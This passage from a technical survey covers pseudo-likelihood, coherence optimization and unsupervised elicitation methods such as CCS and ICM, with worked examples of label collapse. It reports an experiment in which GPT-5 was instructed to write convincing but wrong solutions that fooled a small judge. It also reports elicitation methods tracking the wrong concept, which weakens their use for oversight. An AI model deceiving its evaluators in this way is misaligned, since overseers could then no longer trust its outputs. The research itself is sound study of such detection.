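which is never negative. *Consistent inference of a general model using the pseudo-likelihood method* (2014) similarly treats the method as minimising a KL divergence between data and model. With enough data, the maximum settles on the true parameters, provided that no other parameters give the same conditional probabilities. Hyvärinen (2006), in *Consistency of pseudolikelihood estimation of fully visible Boltzmann machines*, proved this for networks of linked binary variables where the data include every variable. "Enough data" normally means many independent observations of the same set of variables. For a single long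 time series or a single map, as Varin, Reid and Firth explain in *An Overview of Composite Likelihood Methods*, the theory works only if distant parts are independent enough to stand in for separate observations.

Pseudo-likelihood also overstates how much the data show. In the last section's example, an interpretation $s$ (upright or reversed) and an outcome $g$ (good or bad) had the joint distribution $p(s,g) \propto e^{Jsg}$. If $a$ is the probability that $s$ and $g$ agree, an agreeing pair has a joint probability of $a/2$ and a pseudo-likelihood of $a^2$. The same $J$ maximizes the likelihood and the pseudo-likelihood, but the log pseudo-likelihood counts every observation twice, so a posterior for $J$ based on it has about half the correct variance. *Bayesian Inference for Discrete Markov Random Fields Through Coordinate Rescaling* (2026) reports that such posteriors typically understate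 variance. Pseudo-likelihood estimates are also usually noisier than maximum-likelihood estimates, and *An Introduction to Conditional Random Fields* (2010) says that pseudo-likelihood gives poor results more often than good ones in labelling sequences of words.

### A rare pair with a perfect score

All these results compare different parameters on the same data. A learner that chooses its own labels instead compares different values of $y$ under a fixed model, and the consistency proof doesn't cover that comparison.

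Suppose each of two questions has two ordinary answers and one odd answer. The four combinations of ordinary answers have probability 0.2475 each. The two odd answers occur only together, with probability 0.01.

| Pair of answers | Joint probability | Log joint probability (bits) | Log pseudo-likelihood (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any ordinary pair | 0.2475 | −2.01 | −2 |
| The odd pair | 0.01 | −6.64 | 0 |

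If one answer is odd, the other is certain, so the odd pair has a pseudo-likelihood of 1. An ordinary answer leaves two equally likely partners, so each ordinary pair loses one bit per question and has a pseudo-likelihood of 1/4. Choosing the pair with the highest pseudo-likelihood therefore selects the least likely pair that can occur. The five pseudo-likelihoods sum to 2, so they aren't probabilities. *A review on statistical inference methods for discrete Markov random fields* (2017) notes that they would be probabilities only if the variables were independent.

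The number 0.01 appears in none of the conditional probabilities, so the scores would be the same whether the odd pair came up half the time or once in a billion. Pseudo-likelihood therefore couldn't estimate that number even from unlimited data. The consistency argument's condition about other parameters excludes models like this one.

A milder version occurs in language models such as BERT, which predict a hidden piece of text from the text on both sides. Researchers score a sentence with these models by hiding one piece at a time and adding up the log probabilities of the hidden pieces, which gives a log pseudo-likelihood. Kauf and Ivanova (2023) found in *A Better Way to Do Masked Language Model Scoring* that this inflates the scores of rare words. BERT splits "souvenir" into "so", "uven" and "ir", and any one piece is easy to guess from the other two, however surprising the word is.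 Their test sentences contained many such words, and longer sentences even tended to score as more probable.

They fixed this by also hiding the later pieces of the same word, so that the model has to predict the first piece from the rest of the sentence alone. This applies the chain rule of probability within each word. On a grammar test with 67,000 sentence pairs, it raised the largest model's score from 86.5 to 87.5. Hiding the whole word at every step, which ignores the links between its pieces, lowered the score to 85.9.

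### Ten labels and a shared answer

Suppose a learner has to label ten items "yes" or "no" and knows nothing about them. Before labeling any, it treats every frequency of "yes" as equally likely. After $m$ labels, $k$ of them "yes", the next is "yes" with probability $(k+1)/(m+2)$.

If all ten labels are equal, each has probability 10/11 given the other nine. In a five-five split, each label matches only four of the other nine, so its probability is 5/11. The joint probability is the product of each label's probability given only the labels before it. For equal labels it is $\frac12 \cdot \frac23 \cdots \frac{10}{11} = \frac{1}{11}$, and for any particular five-five split it is $\frac{1}{2772}$.

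| Labelling | Log pseudo-likelihood (nats) | Log joint probability (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| All equal | −0.95 | −2.40 |
| Five-five split | −7.88 | −7.93 |

*On the marginal likelihood and cross-validation* (Fong and Holmes, 2019) gives an identity that explains the difference. Suppose we leave out $p$ of the $n$ observations, predict each from the remaining $n-p$, and average the log scores over all such predictions. The log joint probability is the sum of these averages for $p = 1, \dots, n$. The log pseudo-likelihood is $n$ times the first average, where each prediction uses all the other observations. For the ten equal labels, the averages run from −0.10 with one label left out to −0.69 with all ten left out. Pseudo-likelihood omits the later terms, which include the penalty for not knowing in advance what the shared answer will be.

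Fong and Holmes recommend dropping some of those terms when comparing models. In their example with 100 data points and a very vague prior, the full joint probability was higher for a model with no slope than for the true straight line. Scoring only the predictions made after training on half the data corrected this. Their advice makes sense when the data are fixed, because a model shouldn't be penalized for predicting badly before it has seen any data. But when a learner picks its own labels, only those early terms penalize it for making all the labels the same.

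Including that penalty still doesn't prevent collapse in this example. Equal labels score higher under both scores, and the penalty for the shared answer grows only with the logarithm of the number of items, while the gain grows in proportion to the number of items. With 1,000 items, the joint score is −7 for equal labels and −696 for an even split.

The joint probability helps more when the model has some information about the items. Suppose five statements are true and five are false. The model gives 99% probability to a rule under which each label is correct with probability 0.95, and 1% to a rule under which every label is "true". The joint log probability is −0.52 for the correct labels and −4.61 for calling everything true, mostly because the second rule is unlikely. The log pseudo-likelihoods are −0.51 and −0.002, which favours calling everything true, because nine "true" labels already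 make the second rule almost certain. But the joint probability favours the correct labels only when there are fewer than about 90 items, because each further item lowers their score by about 0.05 nats, while the score for calling everything true stays near −4.6.

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) chooses labels with a pseudo-likelihood-type score. Without an added consistency rule, the method rarely gave every example the same label on one dataset, but almost always did on another.

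Mean-field inference drops the dependence between variables, such as the 88% chance that interpretation and outcome agree when $J = 1$ in the upright-or-reversed example. Pseudo-likelihood keeps this dependence but leaves out the probability of the interpretation itself. The joint probability of "upright and good" is $0.5 \times 0.88 = 0.44$, where 0.5 is the probability that the interpretation is upright. Pseudo-likelihood replaces the 0.5 with a second 0.88 and gives 0.78. All of these objectives give "reversed and bad" the same score as "upright and good", so none of them determines the sign.

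### Coherence as a joint probability

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, built a theory around the joint probability. They wanted to explain why language models can become more accurate by training on, or reading, their own answers. Their *deterministic policy* $\pi$ assigns one answer $a_i$ to each question $s_i$, and its *coherence* is

$$\chi(\pi) = \sum_{i} \log_2 P\big(a_i \mid s_i,\ (s_1,a_1), \dots, (s_{i-1},a_{i-1})\big).$$

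Wen and colleagues' *mutual predictability* conditions each answer on all the others, whereas coherence conditions it only on the earlier ones. Qiu and colleagues compare mutual predictability to pseudo-likelihood. They expect mutual predictability and coherence to favour similar policies when there are many questions and a few answers already give the model all the context it can use. In the ten-label example, however, the two objectives differ by 1.45 nats when all the labels are the same and by only 0.04 nats when they are evenly split, so the approximation is worst for the collapsed solution.

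Coherence is a joint log-probability only if the order of the questions makes no difference, that is, if $P(a_1)P(a_2 \mid a_1) = P(a_2)P(a_1 \mid a_2)$. Exact Bayesian inference satisfies this equality. A language model given earlier answers in its prompt, or trained on them, satisfies it only approximately, and nobody has a formal bound on the error.

Searching all policies for the most coherent one takes too long, so Qiu and colleagues use Gibbs sampling, a standard way to draw from a complicated distribution:

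1. Pick a question at random.
2. Take the model's probabilities for its possible answers, given the current answers to all the other questions. Raise them to the power $\beta$ and rescale them to sum to 1.
3. Draw a new answer from these probabilities, replace the old one, and repeat.

In the long run, the sampler visits each policy in proportion to $2^{\beta\chi(\pi)}$. With $\beta = 1$ this is the joint distribution, and a larger $\beta$ (a lower temperature) concentrates it on the most coherent policies. Qiu and colleagues say that the procedure still reaches good policies when the chain rule holds only approximately. But their convergence proof relies on the rule when it moves the resampled question to the end of the order, so the support for convergence in real language models is experimental.

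When labels are sampled in the ten-label example at $\beta = 1$, each all-equal labelling is 252 times as likely as any one five-five split. Only two of the 1,024 labellings are all equal, however, so the sampler produces one of them 18% of the time. This rises to 88% at $\beta = 2$ and 99.9% at $\beta = 4$. A moderate temperature avoids most of the collapse, but the varied labels are no more useful here, because the model has no information about the items.

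The sampler's second step uses the same conditional probabilities as pseudo-likelihood, so it accounts for how improbable a shared cause is only by moving in and out of it. It can't do this in the example with the odd pair, because it would have to pass through a mixture of an odd and an ordinary answer, which has zero probability. If each such mixture instead had a probability of one in a million, the sampler would spend the correct 1% of its time on the odd pair, but it would need about 10,000 draws to leave it each time. At $\beta = 2$ it would need about 100 million. Qiu and colleagues warn that low temperatures can make the sampler slow to explore, and that their guarantee doesn't cover how quickly it converges.

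The paper also describes debate between two copies of a model as Gibbs sampling with two questions, why a claim is true and why it is false. This holds if the two sides take turns. In the paper's pseudocode, however, both sides reply simultaneously to the previous round, so the two arguments from any one round become statistically independent in the long run, whereas coherence is supposed to measure their dependence.

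### What the description-length theorem guarantees

An outcome with probability $P$ takes about $-\log_2 P$ bits to write down in the most efficient code, so a coherent policy is one with a short description. Learning theory favours short descriptions because there are few of them, and a simple policy that fits a set of examples is unlikely to do so by luck. With $N$ correctly labelled questions, Qiu and colleagues show that a policy's accuracy on all questions differs from its accuracy on the labelled ones by at most

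$$\sqrt{\frac{-2\chi(\pi) + \log_2 e + \log_2(1/\delta)}{2N}}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. For a 100-bit policy, 1,000 labelled questions and $\delta = 0.05$, the limit is 32 percentage points.

A constant policy has a very short description, so this limit is tight for it. That does no harm if the labelled questions have varied answers, because the constant policy then gets some of them wrong. A learner that drops the labels and maximises coherence alone loses this check and keeps only the preference for short descriptions.

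Their main result, Theorem 5.5, concerns which distribution $P$ to use for measuring description length. For any distribution $Q$ over policies, the guaranteed accuracy is approximately

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\text{accuracy}] - \sqrt{\frac{2\log_2(1/\delta)}{N}} - \sqrt{\frac{2}{N\log_2(1/\delta)}}\,\big(H(Q) + \mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)\big).$$

The printed theorem adds $H(Q)$, but its proof implies that $H(Q)$ should be subtracted. This error makes the guarantee stronger than it should be but doesn't change which $P$ is best. If the true answers come from the distribution $Q$, the best $P$ is the one closest to $Q$. Qiu and colleagues argue that a pretrained language model is the closest anyone can get.

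The theorem applies only when $\log_2(1/\delta)$ is much larger than the description length. For a 100-bit policy, that means a failure probability far below $2^{-100}$. If $\log_2(1/\delta)$ is 1,000, the theorem guarantees nothing until there are more than 2,000 labelled questions. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that the result maximises a lower bound, which matters only as far as the bound is tight, and that a method with the best worst-case performance can still perform worse than others on typical problems. They ran no direct comparison with other regularisers.

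For the case without a separate accuracy term, they also offer only a conjecture and a heuristic argument. The argument is that a pretrained model already contains the information from its training data, so maximising coherence under that model implicitly includes accuracy on those data. This would require a suitable number of unlabelled questions, and too many from a narrow area could overwhelm what the model learned in training.

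The most coherent policy can still be false. Qiu and colleagues argue that pretraining rules out most such cases, and that the truth needs only to be more coherent than the average policy drawn from the model. The ten-label example shows that beating the average isn't enough. If the truth is nine "yes" and one "no", its log probability is −4.70, better than the average of −5.85, but all "yes" scores −2.40 and is chosen instead. Those labels would be 90% accurate and carry no information. A coherent answer can also track the wrong concept. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), most methods' labels followed political leaning when the prompt asked about factual correctness.

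### Experiments with coherence

Qiu and colleagues' largest experiment used a one-billion-parameter Llama model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They ran 40 rounds of a faster approximation to Gibbs sampling, which resamples many answers at once, on 100 problems at a time. In the best setting, average accuracy on those problems rose from 24.9% to 35.6%. In a second set of runs, accuracy on 200 separate problems rose from about 30% to 38–40%, so the gains weren't limited to the problems being resampled. The model's published score on GSM8K is 44.4%, with different prompting, so the procedure may mostly have recovered an ability that the initial prompts didn't bring out. The experiment is also an easy test for constant collapse, because different problems rarely have the same answer.

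Even so, in preliminary runs, Qiu and colleagues saw occasional mode collapse when the sampler drew every answer using only the current round's answers as context. The sampler settled on a narrow set of coherent but poor answers, which they compare to the effect of raising $\beta$ too fast. Their reported runs draw half the answers using the initial context instead, which helped. This gives the sampler some context from outside the current answers, but the procedure they tested is no longer the one in their convergence theorem.

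In another experiment, a very small model judged GPT-5's solutions to advanced mathematics problems, some of which GPT-5 had been told to make wrong but convincing. The judge gave the deceptive solutions higher probabilities than the honest ones when it scored them individually. Qiu and colleagues subtracted these individual scores from the coherence of about five related solutions, and the honest solutions then scored higher. Because the deception was instructed, they don't know whether the measure would detect deception by a model that had learned it. The same subtraction wouldn't prevent constant collapse. In the ten-label example, it gives equal labels a higher score (+4.5 nats) than an even split (−1.0).

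The clearest loss of variety came from a test in which Claude 3.5 Haiku answered 12 scientific and 4 emotional questions for 2,048 rounds. Although only a quarter of the questions were emotional, the scientific answers gradually took on the style of the emotional ones, until the model called photosynthesis "a sacred invitation to explore the remarkable, infinite creativity of biochemical becoming". Qiu and colleagues describe the setup as lightly cherry-picked, and two other setups gave less consistent results. In the terms used here, this is partial collapse, because the answers still differed but their styles had merged.

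## Finding labels by internal agreement in language models

A pretrained language model has learned a lot about which statements are true and which answers people find helpful. Its output doesn't reliably reflect this knowledge, because the model also learned to imitate people who are wrong. Some researchers try to recover the knowledge without human labels by searching for a set of answers that agree with one another. Giving the same answer to every question can also produce perfect agreement, so these methods need a safeguard against it.

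### Contrast-Consistent Search

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, introduced Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), which uses a model's internal activations and ignores its output. It takes a question such as "Are cats mammals?" and writes it out twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No". The model reads both versions, and a linear probe turns its activations into $p^+$, the probability that the "Yes" version is true, and $p^-$, the same for the "No" version. Exactly one version is true, so the two should add up to 1. The consistency term penalises any departure from this:

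$$L_{\text{consistency}} = \big[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\big]^2.$$

A probe that answers 0.5 to everything makes this term zero. Burns and colleagues therefore added a confidence term,

$$L_{\text{confidence}} = \min\{p^+, p^-\}^2,$$

which is zero only if the probe completely rules out one of the two versions. The total loss for answering 0.5 to everything is then 0.25. A probe that gives both versions the same probability can do slightly better by answering 0.4, which costs 0.2, but it can't reach zero.

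The two terms still allow another constant answer, because a probe that answers "Yes" to every question, with $p^+ = 1$ and $p^- = 0$, has zero loss. CCS excludes this answer by normalising the activations before training. It subtracts the average activation of the "Yes" versions from each "Yes" version, and does the same for the "No" versions. The probe computes a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant $b$, so after the subtraction its average score is $b$ in both groups. It therefore cannot answer "Yes" every time, because that would require a positive average for the "Yes" versions and a negative average for the "No" versions.

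The loss does not determine which of the two opposite readings is correct, since swapping $p^+$ and $p^-$ for every question changes neither term. Burns and colleagues scored both readings against the test labels and reported the better one, so the reported accuracy could not fall below 50%. They noted that conjunctions could identify the correct reading without labels. Negation treats true and false symmetrically, but "A and B" is true only if both parts are, and under a reversed reading it would behave like "A or B".

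CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy over five models and ten datasets, compared with 67.2% for asking the model directly and 83.7% for a probe trained on labels. It also remained accurate when the prompt contained wrong answers for the model to imitate. In the one model that these prompts strongly affected, the accuracy of direct answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS stayed above 82%.

### Any yes-or-no feature fits the loss

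A year later, *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proved that a probe can reach zero CCS loss by tracking any binary feature of the questions, even one unrelated to truth. Let $h$ be any function that assigns 0 or 1 to each question, such as whether the question has an even number of letters. A probe with $p^+ = h$ and $p^- = 1 - h$ is perfectly consistent and confident, so its loss is zero.

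The proof doesn't show that training would find such a probe, or that a linear probe could express it, so Farquhar and colleagues tested this on film reviews. They added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. Accuracy at predicting whether the review was positive fell to 50%, and many of the CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting weights, identified the added word with 100% accuracy. In a more realistic version, the prompt included a randomly chosen opinion from Alice, an expert on film reviews. The probes then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment.

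They also compared CCS with principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which the activations vary most and doesn't use logical consistency. The two methods gave the same answers more often than their accuracies alone would explain. This suggests that the consistency term contributes little and that CCS mostly finds whatever distinguishes the paired activations most strongly.

Later work fixed some of the method's problems. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (Schouten and Bloem, 2025) replaces the training run with an eigenvalue problem that has an exact solution, so the results no longer depend on the starting weights, and accuracy stays similar. The method can still find the wrong concept even when its results are reproducible. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) addresses distracting features by grouping the activations and normalising each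 group separately.

Farquhar and colleagues expected later methods to have the same problem as CCS, even if they used richer kinds of consistency. A language model has to predict text by people with many different political allegiances, cultures and superstitions, so it probably represents what those people believe, and their beliefs can be as consistent as the truth.

### Internal Coherence Maximization, step by step

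Wen and colleagues proposed Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM) in June 2025 and revised their paper in January 2026. ICM works with labels instead of activations. It gives a list of labelled examples to a base model, which has been trained only to predict text, and measures how well the model can predict each label from the others. Wen and colleagues argue that this *mutual predictability* answers Farquhar and colleagues' objection, because the labels must fit a single concept that the model already has.

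Mutual predictability is a pseudo-likelihood, which can be highest when all the labels are equal, so ICM also penalises contradictions. The score of a labelled set $D$ is

$$U(D) = \alpha \sum_i \log P_\theta\big(y_i \mid x_i,\ D \setminus (x_i, y_i)\big) - \mathcal{I}(D),$$

where $P_\theta$ is the base model's probability and $\mathcal{I}(D)$ counts the contradictions. The designer supplies the rule for what counts as a contradiction. For school mathematics problems, two solutions with different final answers can't both be correct. For comparisons, "A is better than B" contradicts "B is better than A".

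There are too many possible labellings to check them all, so ICM builds one up gradually:

1. Pick eight examples, label them at random, and repair any contradictions.
2. Pick another example, which may already have a label. Examples that the rule ties to labelled ones are much more likely to be picked.
3. Give it the label that the model finds most probable in light of all the other labels.
4. Repair any contradictions this causes. For each contradictory pair, list the combinations of labels that the rule allows and choose the one with the highest score.
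5. Keep the change if the total score rises by some amount $\Delta > 0$. If the score falls, keep the change with probability $e^{\Delta/T}$.
6. Lower the temperature $T$ and return to step 2.

Accepting some bad changes early helps the search escape poor labellings. With the published settings, $T$ starts at 10 and is about 1.2 after 2,000 steps, so the chance of accepting a 5-point loss falls from 61% to about 1%. The search takes two to four steps per example on average. It starts with eight labels as a compromise, because starting with none left the task unclear and labelling everything at the start often trapped the search.

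The penalty has little weight in this score. The usual starting value of $\alpha$ is 50, and the published formula counts each contradictory pair twice, so a contradiction lowers the score by as much as losing 0.04 nats of mutual predictability. Suppose the ten labels in the previous section's example belonged to five comparisons, each stated in both orders. Making all the labels equal would add 347 points to the score through predictability and subtract only 10 through the penalty. This may be why Wen and colleagues still found many contradictions after maximising the score alone, which led them to add the repair step.

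### Accuracy against human and golden labels

Wen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 models on ICM's labels and compared the results with training on other labels. TruthfulQA tests common misconceptions. GSM8K is used here for judging solutions to school mathematics problems, and Alpaca for choosing the more helpful and harmless of two responses. In the last task, the model guesses which of two blog posts a man wrote.

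| Task | Golden labels (%) | Human labels (%) | GPT-4o's labels (%) | CCS (%) | ICM (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 78.1 | – | 75.1 | 67.0 | 77.0 |
| TruthfulQA | 92.0 | – | 81.9 | 63.0 | 90.9 |
| Alpaca | – | 65.5 | 65.2 | 53.0 | 68.0 |
| Blog posts | 80.5 | – | 77.0 | – | 79.7 |

The CCS figures are for the best layer and the better sign. Choosing these requires labels, so the real gap is probably larger. On the blog posts, ICM recovered an ability that exceeds that of human annotators, who got only 60% right.

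ICM's labels also worked better than equally accurate labels with random errors. Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026), in *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, found the same when they used ICM to predict how people in different countries answer survey questions. Examples with ICM's labels gave 71.7% accuracy on new questions, compared with 71.2% for examples with the real answers. When they made ICM's labels less coherent but kept them equally accurate, accuracy fell by about eight points, to the level of a prompt with no examples. Consistent mistakes apparently do less harm than scattered ones because the labels still share a pattern the model can learn.

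The largest test produced a reward model for a chat assistant. ICM as described needs every example to fit in one prompt, so Wen and colleagues used a variant that divides the data into parts, fine-tunes a model on all but one part, and has it relabel the remaining part. They labelled 5,000 pairs of responses this way, trained a Claude 4 Sonnet reward model on them, and trained an assistant against it with reinforcement learning. They trained a second assistant against a reward model based on production-grade human labels. The two assistants scored about the same on average, with the unsupervised one ahead on chat and safety and behind on mathematics and code. *Unsupervised Elicitation* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, June 2025) reported an earlier version of the test that used smaller Haiku models.

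The judge in this comparison was another reward model, from Claude 4 Opus, so the result measures agreement with Anthropic's existing standard of quality more directly than quality itself. On its own, the Sonnet reward model was less accurate on average than its counterpart trained on 5,000 human labels. On two difficult test sets, most of the reward models were close to chance, while the one trained on 5,000 human labels reached 66% accuracy. People still had to choose the criterion, "more helpful, harmless, and honest".

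### Removing the consistency rule

Without the consistency rule, Wen and colleagues' search almost always gave every example the same label on Alpaca. This rarely happened on TruthfulQA, where accuracy was only moderately lower than with the rule. Across tasks, the best runs without the rule were often as good as the best runs with it, but the results varied more.

The paper doesn't explain the difference between the two datasets, but the model's confidence in its predictions probably matters. If the model can predict labels with 91% confidence, as its accuracy on TruthfulQA suggests, correct labels have an average log loss of about 0.30 nats. At 68%, the figure for Alpaca, the loss is 0.63 nats, only slightly better than the 0.69 nats from random guessing. Constant labels may have the best score on both datasets, but to reach them on TruthfulQA, the search would have to replace labels that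 the model already predicts confidently.

On Alpaca, the rule makes constant labels impossible. Each comparison appears as two claims, "A is better than B" and "B is better than A", and the rule forbids giving both the same label, so exactly half the claims are labelled true. But the rule allows either claim in a pair to be the true one. Reversing every label in the correct labelling therefore gives another permitted labelling, in which the worse response always wins.

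Wen and colleagues illustrate this with the claims that honesty is more harmless than lying and that writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests, and their opposites. The rule allows one labelling in which both original claims are true and another in which both are false. The first scores higher only because the model learned in pretraining what people mean by "harmless" and "true", so the pretrained model determines which labelling is chosen.

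Mutual predictability makes little use of this anchor once there are many labels. Suppose a model is 99% sure that labels have their usual meanings and gives a 1% chance that someone has reversed them. Suppose also that it would predict each of ten labels with 80% confidence if it knew which meaning applied. The normal labelling then has a joint probability 99 times that of the reversed one, a difference of 4.6 nats in log probability. Their mutual predictability scores differ by only 0.003 nats, because the model can already infer from any nine of the labels whether they are reversed.

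The sign is therefore mostly settled early in the search. Among eight random labels, upright and reversed ones roughly cancel, so the model's 99% confidence decides the next label. But if six or more of the eight are reversed, which happens 14% of the time, this model would assign the reversed reading a higher probability and continue with it.

When Wen and colleagues started the search with entirely wrong labels, using an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on TruthfulQA, accuracy fell only moderately. They attribute this to the search's ability to revisit early labels. But revisiting helps only if the model still gives the literal reading of "true" a higher probability than the reversed one after seeing the wrong labels. In the model described above, eight wrong labels would make the reversed reading 662 times as likely as the literal one. Wrong labels therefore seem to shift the Llama model's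 reading much less, at least for questions like these. A larger model might learn a reversed code from its examples more readily.

### Poems about the sun

ICM depends on what the model learned in pretraining, so it can't find a preference that pretraining didn't make likely. Wen and colleagues imagined someone who prefers any poem that mentions the sun. They generated pairs of poems in which only one used the word "sun". When they asked a 70-billion-parameter model which poem was better, ICM did no better than chance at picking the one with the word.

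Labels based on the sun would be perfectly consistent and, once a few were in the prompt, easy to predict. The search never found them, presumably because it started from random labels and the model's ordinary idea of a good poem. For someone with unusual tastes, the method would return coherent labels that reflect somebody else's taste, and no one could detect the mismatch from the method's score.

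Common moral views are much easier to recover. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026), Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei applied ICM to a collection of crowdsourced moral judgements and reached at least 81% accuracy with each of four models. On a second benchmark, accuracy was highest on questions of everyday right and wrong and lowest on utilitarian comparisons, which ask which of two experiences is more pleasant. One small Llama model reached only 60% on those comparisons. Accuracy here means agreement with the annotators, whose views are likely to be common in pretraining text.

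### How much of the algorithm is necessary?

Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues compared ICM with much simpler methods on the same datasets. They first tried a prompt with a few randomly labeled examples. Depending on the dataset, this closed 53% to 93% of the gap between a prompt with no examples and one with many golden labels. On Alpaca, a single randomly labeled example came within one percentage point of golden examples. The examples seem to help mainly by showing the model what kind of task it faces.

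Adding *bootstrapping* and the consistency rule closed most of the remaining gap, 83–100% with prompting and 91–99% with fine-tuning. Bootstrapping uses the model's predictions from one round as the labelled examples for the next, and the consistency rule is applied after each round. Neither calculates mutual predictability, although bootstrapping probably raises it indirectly.

In the original comparison, Wen and colleagues' prompts also ended with a space, which makes a Llama model more likely to predict a number than a word. Removing the space slightly improved results for prompts without examples and had a larger benefit for prompts with random examples, so some of ICM's apparent advantage came from formatting.

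The second flaw affects the TruthfulQA result. According to Shrivastava and colleagues, the rule there requires two answers to the same question to have the same label if their correct labels match, and different labels otherwise. For example, four answers each name a different city as the largest in Europe that isn't a capital, and the rule requires all four to be labeled true or all four false. They can't all be true, so the model can infer that all four are false. ICM's 90.9% therefore relied on some information from the answer key. This leak probably doesn't explain most of the score, since removing the rule lowered accuracy only moderately.

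They also had trouble reproducing ICM with the official code, even after confirming the settings with its developers. On Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46% before the search had labelled all 256 examples. If the repair step worked, the labels can't have collapsed to a single value, because the rule would have kept them evenly split. The search seems to have drifted towards labels that satisfy the rule but carry little information about which response is better. Stopping it when accuracy peaks would require correct labels to measure accuracy. Mahbub and colleagues and Alizadeh and colleagues got good results from ICM on other data, so it doesn't always fail, but it seems fragile.

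More data didn't help the simpler methods either. When Shrivastava and colleagues enlarged the training set from about 2,000 examples to about 30,000, fine-tuning on golden labels gained roughly ten points. The unsupervised methods mostly stayed level, and some collapsed to 50–55% within two passes through the data. These runs repeatedly replaced the labels with the current model's predictions. Generating the labels once and keeping them fixed prevented the collapse, much as a stop-gradient does for image encoders. They didn't try ICM at this scale because it would take a lot of computation: the number of model evaluations grows with the square of the number of examples. Labelling 256 examples with a 70-billion-parameter model took hours on four high-end processors.

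### Tests with a stronger wrong concept or unbalanced data

All these benchmarks are easy in some respects. They contain about as many true examples as false ones, every example has a definite answer, and the intended concept is the most prominent one. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* drops these conditions one at a time. It tests CCS, principal component analysis and bootstrapping. Bootstrapping is a stand-in for ICM that needs less compute, so the paper's evidence about ICM is indirect.

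One experiment used pairs of solutions to mathematics problems and added an irrelevant feature to one solution in each pair at random. When the feature was an endorsement by a character in the prompt, most methods lost more than ten points. Most lost less than five points when it was extra punctuation, and less than two when it was a change of tense. The loss seems to depend on how prominent the feature is to the model, as Farquhar and colleagues had predicted. On news comments, most methods' labels followed toxicity about as closely as sexual explicitness, or more closely, even when the prompt was about sexual explicitness. Bootstrapping was the exception, which gives some hope for methods that work through prompts.

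Safeguards against constant labels work poorly on unbalanced data. If 99% of the computer commands in a dataset are safe, calling every command safe is 99% accurate but finds no attacks. A method that forces its labels to vary will instead label some safe commands as malicious. Shrivastava and colleagues' bootstrapping fills half of each prompt with examples predicted to be true and half with examples predicted to be false. A batch of 512 commands would contain only about five malicious ones, but a prompt with 32 examples would need 16, so at least 11 safe commands would have to be labeled malicious.

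CCS has a similar weakness. If every claim in the training data is correct, the "Yes" version is always the true one, and subtracting the group averages should remove the information about truth along with the difference in wording. CCS did get worse on mathematics when all the training solutions were correct. Surprisingly, it did about as well as usual, or better, when all of them were wrong.

The researchers compared methods on the commands by measuring how often each one ranked a random safe sequence above a random malicious one, where guessing gives 0.5. When at least 99% of the training commands were safe, no method that relied only on unlabelled data exceeded 0.75. A probe trained on labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger reached 0.87 with a 70-billion-parameter model, but only 0.67 with an 8-billion-parameter one. These labels had nothing to do with computer security,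 but the probe learned from them which direction in the larger model's activations corresponded to "true".

The methods were also too confident about questions with no definite answer. The researchers mixed mathematics solutions with political opinions. A good method should give the opinions intermediate scores, but every unsupervised method spread its scores for them almost as widely as its scores for the mathematics. People would use these methods where they have no labels to check against, so such failures could go unnoticed.

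A few outside labels can greatly improve accuracy if they are for the right questions. Mahbub and colleagues found that ICM did worst on the opinions of people in Nigeria, Indonesia and Britain. For each country, they took the four questions whose inferred labels were least predictable to the model, fixed those labels to the real survey answers, and ran the search again. Accuracy for Nigeria rose by 33 percentage points to 70%, compared with 42% when they chose the four questions at random. They used a single fixed random seed, so some of the gain may be luck. The coherence score fell as accuracy rose, so the first search had found labels for Nigeria that were more coherent but less accurate.

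## Learning a reward decoder and a policy from unexplained feedback

The label-free methods in the last section could rely on a pretrained model that had already learned what people mean by words like "true" and "harmless". A prosthetic arm that has to adapt to its wearer's signals has no such model to start from. In *Interaction-Grounded Learning*, Xie, Langford and colleagues (2021) studied when such a learner can still work out both what the signals mean and what to do.

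In each round, the learner sees a *context* $x$, such as an image, and picks an action $a$ from $K$ options. The environment then produces a hidden reward $r$ of 0 or 1 and shows the learner *feedback* $y$, such as a gesture or a recording of brain activity. The learner has to find a policy $\pi$ and a decoder $\psi$ that maps feedback to a number between 0 and 1. The policy's true value $V(\pi)$ is its average hidden reward, but the learner can measure only the average decoded reward, $V(\pi, \psi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[\psi(y)]$.

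This is the score $J$ from the two-button device, so a decoder that outputs 1 for all feedback again gets the maximum.

### Subtracting a bad policy

Xie and colleagues instead maximise the decoded reward *relative to* that of a policy known to be bad, such as choosing at random:

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi, \psi) = V(\pi, \psi) - V(\pi_{\text{bad}}, \psi).$$

The bad policy plays a similar role to the negatives in contrastive learning. A constant decoder now scores 0 because it gives both policies the same decoded reward.

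To see what else the subtraction does, suppose that the feedback depends on the context and action only through the reward. This is the *conditional independence* assumption. It would hold for a user who reacts to every success in one way and to every failure in another, whatever the learner did. Let $\psi_1$ and $\psi_0$ be the decoder's average outputs after good and bad outcomes, and let $R(x,a)$ be the chance that action $a$ earns the reward. Then

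$$\mathbb{E}[\psi(y) \mid x, a] = \psi_0 + R(x,a)\,(\psi_1 - \psi_0).$$

Averaging over the policy's choices gives $V(\pi,\psi) = \psi_0 + V(\pi)(\psi_1 - \psi_0)$. The same formula holds for the bad policy, so $\psi_0$ cancels when the two are subtracted:

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi, \psi) = \big(V(\pi) - V(\pi_{\text{bad}})\big)\,(\psi_1 - \psi_0).$$

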